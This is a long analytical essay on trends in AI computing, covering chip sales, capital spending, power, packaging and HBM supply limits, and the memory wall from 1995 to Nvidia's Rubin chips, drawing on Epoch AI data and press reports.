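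*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecasts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that developers cannot keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, as rapidly as they have been. Once it takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. Forecasters can check that limit against what companies spend, including on AI chips, without waiting for the horizon's growth to slow.

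## Sales of AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The computing power of AI chips is growing faster than any other measure of computing, and most of it is in data centres that are not on the TOP500 list. Nobody publishes a full count of these chips, so Epoch AI estimates it from sales. Its estimate of annual growth fell from 3.3-fold in January 2026 to 2.5-fold in October, mostly because the two estimates cover different periods. The data are not enough to tell whether growth is still slowing.

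### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It estimates Nvidia's sales by splitting the company's reported revenue among chip models, using its earnings commentary, and dividing each model's share by an estimated price. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit operations per second, without accounting for memory. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

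Most of the estimates have 90% intervals that extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable and the Amazon figures the least. To convert companies' financial quarters to calendar quarters, the researchers assume a constant rate of sales within each reporting period, which smooths out sudden changes.

The series counts chips when they are sold, so it includes some that are not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months. By the end of 2025, buyers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, which happens to be close to the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two.

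### From 6-fold to 2.5-fold

For the January figure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of quarterly sales since 2022. By this estimate, sales grew 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every 7 months (6 to 8). In October it split the period in two and estimated that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months.

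The new rate lies outside the old interval, but the two results are compatible because the interval measures only the scatter around a single exponential and does not allow for a change in the growth rate. A line fitted from 2022 averages the surge that followed ChatGPT with the slower growth after it. The totals in the table, in thousands of H100-equivalents, come from Epoch AI's January 2026 chip-by-chip estimates.

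| Quarter | All five designers | Nvidia alone | Nvidia's growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91 | 77 | |
| Q4 2023 | 534 | 450 | 5.8-fold |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361 | 832 | 2.4-fold |
| Q4 2024 | 1,903 | 1,238 | 2.8-fold |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892 | 2,373 | 2.9-fold |

Nvidia's column is a safer guide to growth than the total, because the figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. Any fit that starts earlier overstates the total's growth, because the three companies' sales are added all at once. They made up a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of 2024 in the chip-by-chip estimates, although Epoch AI puts them below 10% of production at that point and expects the gap to have little effect.

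Nvidia's growth slowed sharply in the first half of 2024 and then stayed close to 3-fold until late 2025. The earlier surge was unusual for Nvidia, whose installed computing power had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. The slowdown since 2023 therefore looks like a return to the older trend after a one-off jump in demand.

The October analysis also found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant, and about ten quarters of data is a short series for measuring a change in slope. According to the analysis, the apparent slowdown may instead reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet booked any revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

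### Additions and the installed total

The 2.5-fold growth is in additions, the computing power sold each quarter. The installed total is the sum of all past additions minus retired chips. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because there are still few of them. The total can keep growing after additions stop growing. If buyers added 13 million H100-equivalents every year to a stock of 20 million, the total would rise by 65% in the first year, 39% in the second and 28% in the third. This linear growth is the second of Ord's three kinds of slowdown.

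If the computing power added each year grows by a constant factor g, the total eventually grows by the same factor and equals g/(g − 1) times the latest year's additions, or 1.67 times for g = 2.5. Before that, the two can grow at different rates, as in 2025, when the total tripled while additions grew 2.7-fold.

A slowdown appears in the computing power added each year before it appears in the total, although the yearly additions are noisier. Suppose buyers added 1 unit of computing power last year and own 1.67 units in all. The table compares additions that keep growing 2.5-fold a year with additions that grow by factors of 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1 in the next four years.

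| Year | Additions, steady growth | Additions, slowing growth | Total, steady growth | Total, slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 4.2 | 26.0 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 4.6 | 65.1 | 15.6 |

After four years of exponential growth, additions and the total are both 39 times as large. On the slowing path, additions are 4.6 times as large and the total is 9.4 times as large. This path is roughly what a logistic curve would produce in the years before its inflection point. After one year, though, the two totals differ by only 14% and the two additions by 25%, well within the error of a typical estimate.

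### More chips, faster chips and more money

Growth in computing power is the product of growth in the number of chips and growth in the speed of each chip. It is also the product of growth in spending and growth in the computing power that a dollar buys. The table shows both breakdowns for Nvidia, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Growth factor | Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
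| Number of chips | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| Speed per chip | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Spending on chips | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Computing power sold | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Growth in the computing power sold in 2023 came mostly from higher spending. Buyers paid about $2.5 billion for Nvidia's AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and $11.4 billion a year later. By 2025 spending was growing only 1.7-fold a year, and better chips partly offset the slowdown. Nvidia sold about a million chips in the third quarter of 2025, slightly fewer than a year before, but its new Blackwell models performed about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100.

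Although the number of chips stayed flat, factories had to produce far more silicon, because a Blackwell chip consists of two large pieces of silicon and an H100 has one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, allows for this by measuring performance per area of silicon. It predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from higher production. If additions to the stock keep growing at Epoch AI's rate, the total will pass the forecast's 100 million H100-equivalents before the end of 2027.

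The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown at a similar pace, rising 2.5-fold a year since 2019. This figure comes from records of 500 machines, which cover perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. The number of chips in a machine and the performance of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2024 xAI had built one with 200,000. Hardware cost and power demand both doubled every year. A dollar therefore bought only about 25% more performance each year, and most of the growth came from larger budgets.

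Chip designers can probably keep making each chip faster for some years. Most of the growth over the whole period came from spending, which is easier to check against known limits.

### Money

The largest buyers are five companies that run huge data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI found that their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on buildings and equipment, grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before such investments, grew about 23% a year over the same period. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

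The crossing falls between the second and fourth quarters, depending on the fit's starting date. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already happened by the second quarter. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. On Epoch AI's fitted trends, Oracle had already crossed, while Microsoft would not cross until 2028.

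Companies can keep spending after their capex exceeds their cash flow, because all five are profitable and can borrow, issue shares or use their savings. But the ratio of capex to cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70/1.23, or 1.38, each year. Four years after the crossing, capex would be 3.6 times cash flow, and the companies would need outside money for nearly three-quarters of it. Investors would have to believe in very large future profits from AI.

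So far the five companies have kept paying. According to The Next Web, analysts' consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Customers other than these five accounted for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and revenue from them had almost tripled in a year.

World output sets a harder limit. As of May 2026, Epoch AI expects total AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If capex then grew 70% a year, it would equal today's world output in under nine years. Epoch AI concludes that computing power cannot keep growing at this pace "unless the world fundamentally changes soon", for example because AI speeds up the whole economy.

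A spending limit would most likely slow exponential growth rather than end it. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so additions of computing power would grow by that much even with a constant budget. If capital spending grew only as fast as cash flow has, additions would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year (1.23 × 1.3). That would still be much faster than Moore's law, but additions would increase 6.6-fold over four years instead of 39-fold.

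The leading AI developers could notice a slowdown later or more abruptly than everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of the previous two years. If two companies with a fifth of the total quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

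### Power, construction and packaging

The Nvidia chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 would draw about 0.66 gigawatts of electricity at full load, and those sold a year later would draw 1.27 gigawatts. A data centre uses roughly twice as much as its chips because it also powers cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI estimated the total power capacity of AI data centres at tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

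Since chips become about 1.3 times as energy-efficient each year, a 2.5-fold increase in computing power requires about 1.9 times as much electricity. After four years at this rate, additions of power capacity would have to be about 14 times their present size. Utilities need years to build power plants and transmission lines, so a shortage of power could slow the growth even if the money were available. This slowdown would appear late in the sales data, because buyers can order chips before they have the electricity to run them.

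The capacity of the largest single data centre already reflects construction times. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from August 2024 to May 2026, from 80,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate uses ten data points, and simulated errors in them gave rates between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, when Google's Goodnight should reach 2 million. Two sites of about 3.5 million should follow around the end of that year.

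If these plans hold, the record will be nearly flat for more than a year and then jump back towards the old trend. A logistic curve fitted in the summer of 2027 would level off a little above 1.1 million, even though the construction plans, which Epoch AI derives from satellite images, permits and company statements, imply further growth. The plans could prove wrong, since delays are more common than early completion.

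Advanced packaging joins the processor silicon and its HBM stacks into one unit. TSMC does this for most AI chips and also makes nearly all the processors. According to a March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were packaging and HBM rather than the supply of processor silicon. An ordinary shortage like this would hold additions to computing power constant until suppliers had expanded.

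Nvidia's orders give some idea of how much suppliers are expanding. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the company's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory. It expects to fulfil $203 billion of the total in the financial year that begins in early 2027. These commitments suggest that Nvidia does not expect sales to level off soon, although its expectations could be wrong, as Intel's were about clock speed.

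### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Some observers think the long-run trend is steeper than an exponential. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, extends Ray Kurzweil's chart of the computing speed that $1,000 buys. On this view the logarithm of price-performance itself curves upwards, as in

C = e^(a·e^(bt))

Here C is computing speed per $1,000, t is time, and a and b are constants. The doubling time is 0.693/(ab·e^(bt)), which shrinks every year. The post put the doubling time at 0.93 years in 2023 and projected roughly a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, compared with about 10-fold under ordinary exponential growth.

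The argument for the steeper curve has the same structure as Kurzweil's argument about successive S-curves. Studies of recent chips cover only one technology, and they overestimate the doubling time if that technology is late in its life. If price-performance did improve as fast as the steeper curve implies, additions of computing power could keep growing 2.5-fold a year with hardly any growth in spending, and the limit on spending would matter much less.

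One commenter, a former chip designer, objected that improvement had slowed. He or she calculated that price-performance took six years to improve 100-fold from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years after that, which lengthened the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.7 years. Others pointed to physical limits on the energy of a calculation and asked for a theoretical reason to expect this curve. Performance figures also depend heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. The post listed Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card at 83 trillion operations per second, but a commenter noted that its specialised units could do 661 trillion at 8-bit precision.

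The post's author replied that price is in the denominator, so cheaper manufacturing and lower profits could drive the curve even if chips improved slowly. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the autumn of 2026. Selling at cost would cut its prices by about three quarters, but only once, and would leave Nvidia no money to design the next chip.

The data since 2023 support the critics. A doubling every 0.93 years would have improved price-performance nearly 8-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, and the post predicted that the doubling time would keep shrinking. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 1.7 years for the chips that companies bought, which gives an improvement of only about 3-fold. The comparison is imperfect, because the post's latest data point is a cheap graphics card for games and companies do not always buy the best-value chips.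 Still, price-performance would need to improve more than 100-fold in the four years to 2030 to reach the projection. A new technology could do this in principle, but none is close to mass production.

### A pause between generations or a lasting slowdown

Nvidia's previous change of chip generation, to Blackwell, gives some idea of what a pause looks like. In the middle two quarters of 2024, before Blackwell, the computing power Nvidia sold grew by 19% and 22% from one quarter to the next. It grew by 49% in the quarter when Blackwell sales began and 37% in the next, then by 12%. Growing 2.5-fold a year requires an average of 26% a quarter, so the mid-2024 figures alone would have suggested a slowdown. Growth was lower in those quarters because customers were already buying the last of one product and could not yet get the next.

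If the dip in 2026 is a similar pause, additions should rise faster than 26% a quarter for at least two or three quarters as Rubin sales grow, and annual growth would return to about 2.5-fold or more. If the slowdown is lasting, annual growth would be lower for Rubin than it was for Blackwell at the same stage of sales. Comparing the two generations at the same stage avoids mistaking the early rise in sales of a new product for an acceleration.

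About four quarters of data should be enough to tell a large slowdown from no slowdown. If additions of computing power grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, they fall about 10% further behind each quarter. After a year the gap is a factor of 1.56, just beyond the typical error of a single estimate. Fewer quarters may be enough, because errors in a chip's assumed price carry over from quarter to quarter and so partly cancel in growth rates. But an error in a new chip's price would first enter the estimates during the very quarters being tested for a slowdown.

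If additions of computing power slowed while spending kept its pace, the likely cause would be higher prices or poor value from the newest chips. If spending slowed for several quarters during a successful launch, a limit on money would be the better explanation. A forecaster could call the curve logistic only if additions stopped rising and then fell, with no new generation of chips to lift them again.

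The first figures after the October analysis are evidence against a lasting slowdown. NVIDIA (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to 26 October 2025, 66% more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reports $107.6 billion for the same quarter of 2026, an increase of 110%, and nearly $20 billion in company-wide revenue from Rubin. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

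If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, Nvidia's revenue implies that the computing power it sold grew about 2.7-fold. The real figure could be lower, because the revenue includes networking equipment and ordinary processors, and because buyers may be paying more for the same chip. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Scarcity can raise revenue while the number of chips grows slowly, so the count of H100-equivalents through 2027 will be better evidence of growth in computing power than revenue.

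## Processor speed and memory speed since 1995

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so a new chip can count for twice as much as an older one without loading data any faster. John Ousterhout had already found in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. Wulf and McKee named the problem in *Hitting the Memory Wall* (1995) and tried to calculate when it would become serious.

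### The forecast of 1995

Their calculation starts from the average time a processor takes to fetch an item of data:

t = p·t_c + (1 − p)·t_m

Here p is the share of fetches served from the cache, the small SRAM store on the processor chip. Such a fetch takes time t_c, and a fetch from DRAM takes time t_m.

Wulf and McKee set the cache access time, t_c, to one clock cycle and assumed a perfect cache, which never discards anything the program will need again, so only the first use of each item goes to DRAM. They assumed that these first uses made up 1% of all fetches and that a DRAM access took four cycles in 1995. An average fetch would then take 0.99 + 0.01 × 4, or 1.03 cycles, so DRAM added only 3% to the average fetch time.

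"Hitting the Memory Wall" (1995) projected that processors would get 80% faster every year and DRAM only 7%. The ratio of two exponentials is also exponential, so the ratio of processor speed to DRAM speed would grow by a factor of 1.68 a year.

| Year | DRAM fetch (cycles) | Average fetch (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 726 | 8.3 |
| 2010 | 9,780 | 99 |

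In most programs, at least one instruction in five accesses memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory speed alone determines the running time. On these figures, the average passes five cycles after almost nine years, around the end of 2003.

The predicted date changes little with the inputs. Cutting the miss rate fivefold, to 0.2%, delays it by three years. If processors improve by 50% a year instead of 80%, the date is about 14 years away. Wulf and McKee still wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too", since earlier forecasts of this kind had failed because of unstated assumptions.

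### Why the wall came late

By 2008 most programs had still not hit the memory wall. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) gives several reasons. Caches had grown from kilobytes to megabytes and now had three levels. Processors had begun to prefetch data, loading them before the program requested them. Manufacturers had also moved the memory controller onto the processor chip.

HPCwire put the response time of DRAM at roughly 100 times that of cache, while the growth rates of 1995 imply a factor of about 3,500 for 2008. Much of the difference arose because clock speeds stopped rising in 2004. On a 3.2-gigahertz processor from 2008, a 50-nanosecond DRAM access takes 160 cycles. If 1% of fetches missed the cache, the average fetch would take 2.6 cycles, about half of Wulf and McKee's limit. Like Gelsinger in 2001, Wulf and McKee had extrapolated exponential growth that was about to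 end.

Ertl, in *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, disputes the assumption that the miss rate is fixed. The number of first-time misses depends on how much data a program touches, and hardly at all on how long it runs. A program that works on the same gigabyte for an hour has no more first-time misses once it has loaded that gigabyte. The time lost to these misses is at most the memory used divided by the bandwidth, and Ertl put this limit at a few seconds. Processors had also begun to load larger blocks at each miss, from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 to 128 on the Pentium 4. Ertl accepts that the gap between processor and memory speed was widening and that some programs would become limited by memory, but doubts that their number would grow, because caches and software were improving too.

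Caches work well for ordinary programs, but they do not help a program that repeatedly reads through more data than any cache can hold. The time for each pass is the total amount of data divided by the memory bandwidth. A language model works this way when it reads all its stored parameters for each new piece of text, so the memory bottleneck that caches had postponed returned with AI.

The memory bottleneck returned as a limit on bandwidth, whereas Wulf and McKee's t_m is a latency, the wait for a single item. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, found that bandwidth in four computer technologies had improved 120-fold to 2,200-fold over 20 to 25 years, but latency only 4-fold to 20-fold. Requesting data early can hide latency when a chip's data needs are predictable, as they usually are for an AI chip, but it cannot make up for a lack of bandwidth.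 Burger, Goodman and Kägi had argued in a University of Wisconsin-Madison report that bandwidth across the edge of the chip would become a growing limit.

### Twenty years of divergence

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI and Memory Wall* that the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years over a 20-year period, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the full 20 years, these rates compound to increases of about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. The number of bytes a machine could load from DRAM per operation therefore fell by a factor of about 600.

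The 60,000-fold growth in arithmetic speed needs to be discounted somewhat, because part of it comes from a choice about how to use the silicon. The series starts with the R10000, a processor of the 1990s, and ends with chips built for AI. Gholami and colleagues point out that AI chips reach their peak speeds partly by giving up caches to make room for more arithmetic units.

Chips also became faster by calculating with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) tracked 47 AI chips from 2010 onwards and found that their speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years. Later figures from Epoch AI give the same doubling time for 16-bit numbers, or 36% a year. At that rate, speed would increase about 470-fold in twenty years. Shorter number formats account for much of the rest of the increase. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, 16-bit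 arithmetic on specialised matrix units was on average 8 times as fast, 8-bit arithmetic 13 times and 4-bit arithmetic 18 times.

This correction matters less for memory than it first appears, because shorter numbers also take up fewer bytes and the same bandwidth delivers more of them. The H100 can load about 1.7 numbers per thousand operations whether the numbers have 16 bits or 8. But it does 16-bit operations 15 times as fast as 32-bit ones, and the numbers are only half as long. A program running at full speed therefore needs 7.5 times as many bytes per second, unless it reuses each number more often.

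If the numbers in Gholami and colleagues' series shrank from 32 to 16 bits, measuring memory bandwidth in numbers instead of bytes reduces the gap from about 600-fold to about 300-fold. Estimates of how fast the gap is growing differ. It doubles every 2.2 years on Gholami and colleagues' figures, but only about every five years on Epoch AI's figures for 32-bit arithmetic, with bandwidth doubling every 4.1 years. Epoch AI's measure leaves out the matrix units that do most AI work, so the true rate for AI is probably between the two.

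### Nvidia's chips from the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's recent chips allow a cleaner comparison because they all have matrix units for short number formats. The A100's figures come from an Nvidia data sheet, most of those for the H100, H200 and Blackwell from a comparison Nvidia published in 2025, and Rubin's from its Nvidia product page. The speeds Nvidia lists for the H100 assume that the chip can skip many zeros, which doubles them. The 16-bit speed listed for Blackwell Ultra appears to assume the same, so the table halves both.

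| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (10¹⁵) | 16-bit operations per second (10¹⁵) | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bytes per 1,000 8-bit operations | Bytes per 1,000 16-bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.62 | 0.31 | 80 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| H100 (2022) | 2.0 | 0.99 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| H200 (2024) | 2.0 | 0.99 | 141 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 192 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
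| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Rubin (2026) | 17.5 | 4.0 | 288 | 19.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

In six years, 8-bit speed rose 28-fold, bandwidth 9.4-fold and capacity 3.6-fold. The next table shows these increases as growth per two years, alongside the older estimates.

| Growth per two years | Gholami and colleagues | Epoch AI, 2010 to 2023 | A100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
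| Arithmetic speed | 3.0 | 1.8 (32-bit) | 3.0 (8-bit), 2.3 (16-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Memory capacity per chip | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Links between chips | 1.4 | | 1.7 |

Bandwidth has grown faster since 2020 than in either of the older estimates, because these chips use HBM and each generation of HBM was much faster than the last. In 8-bit arithmetic, the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth still widened, and a Rubin chip can load only a third as many bytes per operation as an A100. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gap hardly widened. Most of the arithmetic capacity Nvidia added in Rubin is for shorter formats, so its 16-bit speed rose only 1.6-fold over Blackwell while bandwidth rose 2.4-fold. In 4-bit arithmetic, the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed has been steady for one generation, at 0.53 bytes per thousand operations for Blackwell Ultra and 0.55 for Rubin.

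The result also depends on the starting point. According to Lockwood, Nvidia first sold the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and released the 80-gigabyte version shortly after. If the first version is the starting point, the bytes per 8-bit operation fell by a little more than half, from 2.5 to 1.1.

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and nearly 1.8 times the capacity, which suggests that Nvidia expected customers to pay for memory alone. Changes to the plans for Rubin suggest the same. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised the chip's planned bandwidth from 13 terabytes per second in early 2025 to 22 in January 2026, then lowered it to 19.2 in September, when the first large shipments were about to begin. Rubin's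 peak arithmetic speed stayed the same. In Nvidia's standard eight-chip server, the new figures come to 16.25 terabytes per second for each chip, or one byte per thousand 8-bit operations.

### Why memory improves more slowly

A DRAM chip reads a cell by connecting its capacitor to a long wire that many cells share. The wire starts at half the supply voltage V, and the charge in the cell moves it up or down by

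ΔV = (V/2) · C / (C + C_w)

C is the capacitance of the cell and C_w is the capacitance of the wire. If V is 1.1 volts and the wire has five times the capacitance of the cell, the voltage moves by 92 millivolts, which a sensing circuit has to distinguish from electrical noise. If the cell's capacitance halves, the signal drops to 50 millivolts.

A smaller DRAM cell therefore has to hold nearly as much charge as a larger one. Capacitance depends on the surface area of the capacitor, so manufacturers build capacitors as tall, thin columns. If a column's footprint halves, its radius shrinks by a factor of 1.4, and the column has to be 1.4 times as tall to keep the same surface area, which doubles its ratio of height to width. Each generation needs deeper and narrower holes, which are harder to etch and to fill evenly. Logic transistors, by contrast, benefit from lower capacitance.

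The shared wires also help explain why latency has improved so little. Shorter wires would respond faster, but the chip would need more sensing circuits, which take up space and raise the cost of each bit. Slides published by the OpenPOWER Foundation include a projection for graphics chips from 2004 to 2014 in which transistor count times clock speed rises 40-fold and memory bandwidth rises 9-fold, while memory latency falls only from 40 to 23 nanoseconds.

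SRAM has no capacitor to fill, but its cells are large. Tam, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension*, put an SRAM cell at 140 F² and a DRAM cell at 6 to 12 F², where F is the smallest width that a manufacturing process can print. An SRAM cell stores its bit in two halves that hold each other in place and have to match closely. Random differences between very small transistors can upset this balance, so designers cannot shrink SRAM transistors as freely as those in arithmetic circuits. TSMC's SRAM cell measures about 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process, although the newer process packs logic about 1.6 times as densely. A designer who wants the same amount of cache per arithmetic circuit in the newer process has to give the cache a larger share of the chip.

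The data must also cross the edge of the chip. HBM can use only two of the processor's four edges, because the chip needs the other two for its remaining connections (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). Doubling the density of transistors lets the chip do twice the arithmetic but doesn't lengthen its edges.

The OpenPOWER Foundation's slides also reproduce growth rates from a 1998 textbook by William Dally and John Poulton. Each year, the number of pins on a chip package rose by 11%, and total bandwidth to and from the chip by 28%. The chip's arithmetic capability, measured as the number of devices divided by the time each needs to switch, rose by 71% a year. At these rates, bandwidth grows 1.6-fold and capability 2.9-fold every two years, almost exactly the two-year growth rates that Gholami and colleagues later measured over two decades. Unlike the end of rising clock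 speeds, the divergence between arithmetic and bandwidth was clear from the growth rates long before it limited most programs.

Faster signals on each wire can make up for a shortage of wires only to a point, because at high frequencies signals degrade over short distances. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that Nvidia could not maintain signal quality in Rubin's chip-to-chip links at the required 56 gigahertz and lowered the frequency to 47. The links' bandwidth fell by about the same proportion, from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second.

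### What stacking gains and what it costs

HBM's dense wiring and stacked layers make better use of the limited space along the processor's edge. A stack of HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell, needs more than a thousand wires to the processor. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wires that close together, so manufacturers mount the processor and the stacks on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring.

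Three changes account for the 9.4-fold growth in bandwidth from the A100 to Rubin. The number of stacks rose from five to eight, a factor of 1.6. The number of data wires per stack doubled from 1,024 to 2,048. The speed of each wire rose from 3.2 to 9.4 billion bits per second, a factor of 2.9. Rubin's memory has 16,384 data wires in total, each running somewhat faster than the 8 billion bits per second in the industry standard for HBM4.

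A planned variant called Rubin CPX would have cheaper memory but much less bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, it would use GDDR7, a type of DRAM common in graphics cards that costs less than half as much per gigabyte as Rubin's memory. Its 512 wires would each carry 32 billion bits per second, for a total of 2 terabytes per second, about a tenth of Rubin's bandwidth.

Some of HBM's extra cost comes from the vertical wires, which take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Patel and colleagues compare two chips from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. The ordinary DDR4 chip stored 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and the HBM3 chip stored 0.16, little more than half as much.

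Taller stacks are also more likely to be defective. A stack of eight DRAM layers on a base chip has eight bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of these stacks will work, compared with 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks. If each bond succeeds 97% of the time, only 61% of 16-layer stacks will work. Patel and colleagues add that real yields fall faster than this, because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up in a tall stack.

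Heat is another difficulty because DRAM leaks more charge when it is hot, and the layers in the middle of a stack are hard to cool. The base of the stack also has to send power up through all the layers, and refreshing the cells uses a lot of that power. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the most common reason AI chips fail.

The height of the stack is also limited. The industry standard long allowed 720 micrometres, and manufacturers fitted 12 layers within it by thinning the layers and the gaps between them. The standards body then raised the limit to 775 micrometres, the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer, which leaves room for 16 layers. A taller stack would stand above the processor beside it. Bonding the layers directly, without tiny solder bumps between them, would save height, but manufacturers have repeatedly postponed this because it is expensive and prone to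 defects.

### Are memory cells closer to saturation than logic?

SRAM cells are clearly closer than logic to a scaling limit. Logic density is also growing much more slowly than before 2020, but it rose by more than half in a process generation in which the SRAM cell did not shrink at all.

The best evidence here for DRAM comes from HBM, where Micron's new generation, HBM4, is 2.3 times as fast as its HBM3E but holds no more per layer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026), the 12-layer stacks of both generations hold 36 gigabytes, and the 16-layer HBM4 stack, which Micron has sent to customers as samples, holds 48 gigabytes. All three hold 3 gigabytes per layer, so capacity grows only by adding layers, and going from 12 to 16 adds a third. Nvidia's Rubin has exactly as much memory as Blackwell Ultra. Its successor, Rubin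 Ultra, was to have a terabyte, but Nvidia has reportedly tested versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

One generation without growth per layer is weak evidence of a plateau, and Burg and Ausubel's limit on transistor density shows how easily a pause can be mistaken for a plateau. Flash memory, which stores files on phones and computers, ran into a similar limit, and manufacturers got past it by stacking cells within a single chip. DRAM makers are trying to do the same, but the capacitor makes it harder. DRAM capacity could therefore go through another wave of growth even if cell size stays flat, though not from shrinking alone.

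Bandwidth, by contrast, has been growing faster than before, but two of the three components of its growth since 2020 are hard to repeat. Wider stacks and additional stacks both need more room at the edge, which designers get mainly by joining more pieces of silicon in one package. Wulf and McKee had already observed that every remedy they knew gave a "one-time" boost. If only the speed of each wire improved, and at its recent pace, bandwidth would grow about 1.4-fold every two years instead of 2.1-fold. With 8-bit arithmetic still growing 3.0-fold, the gap would double in under two years.

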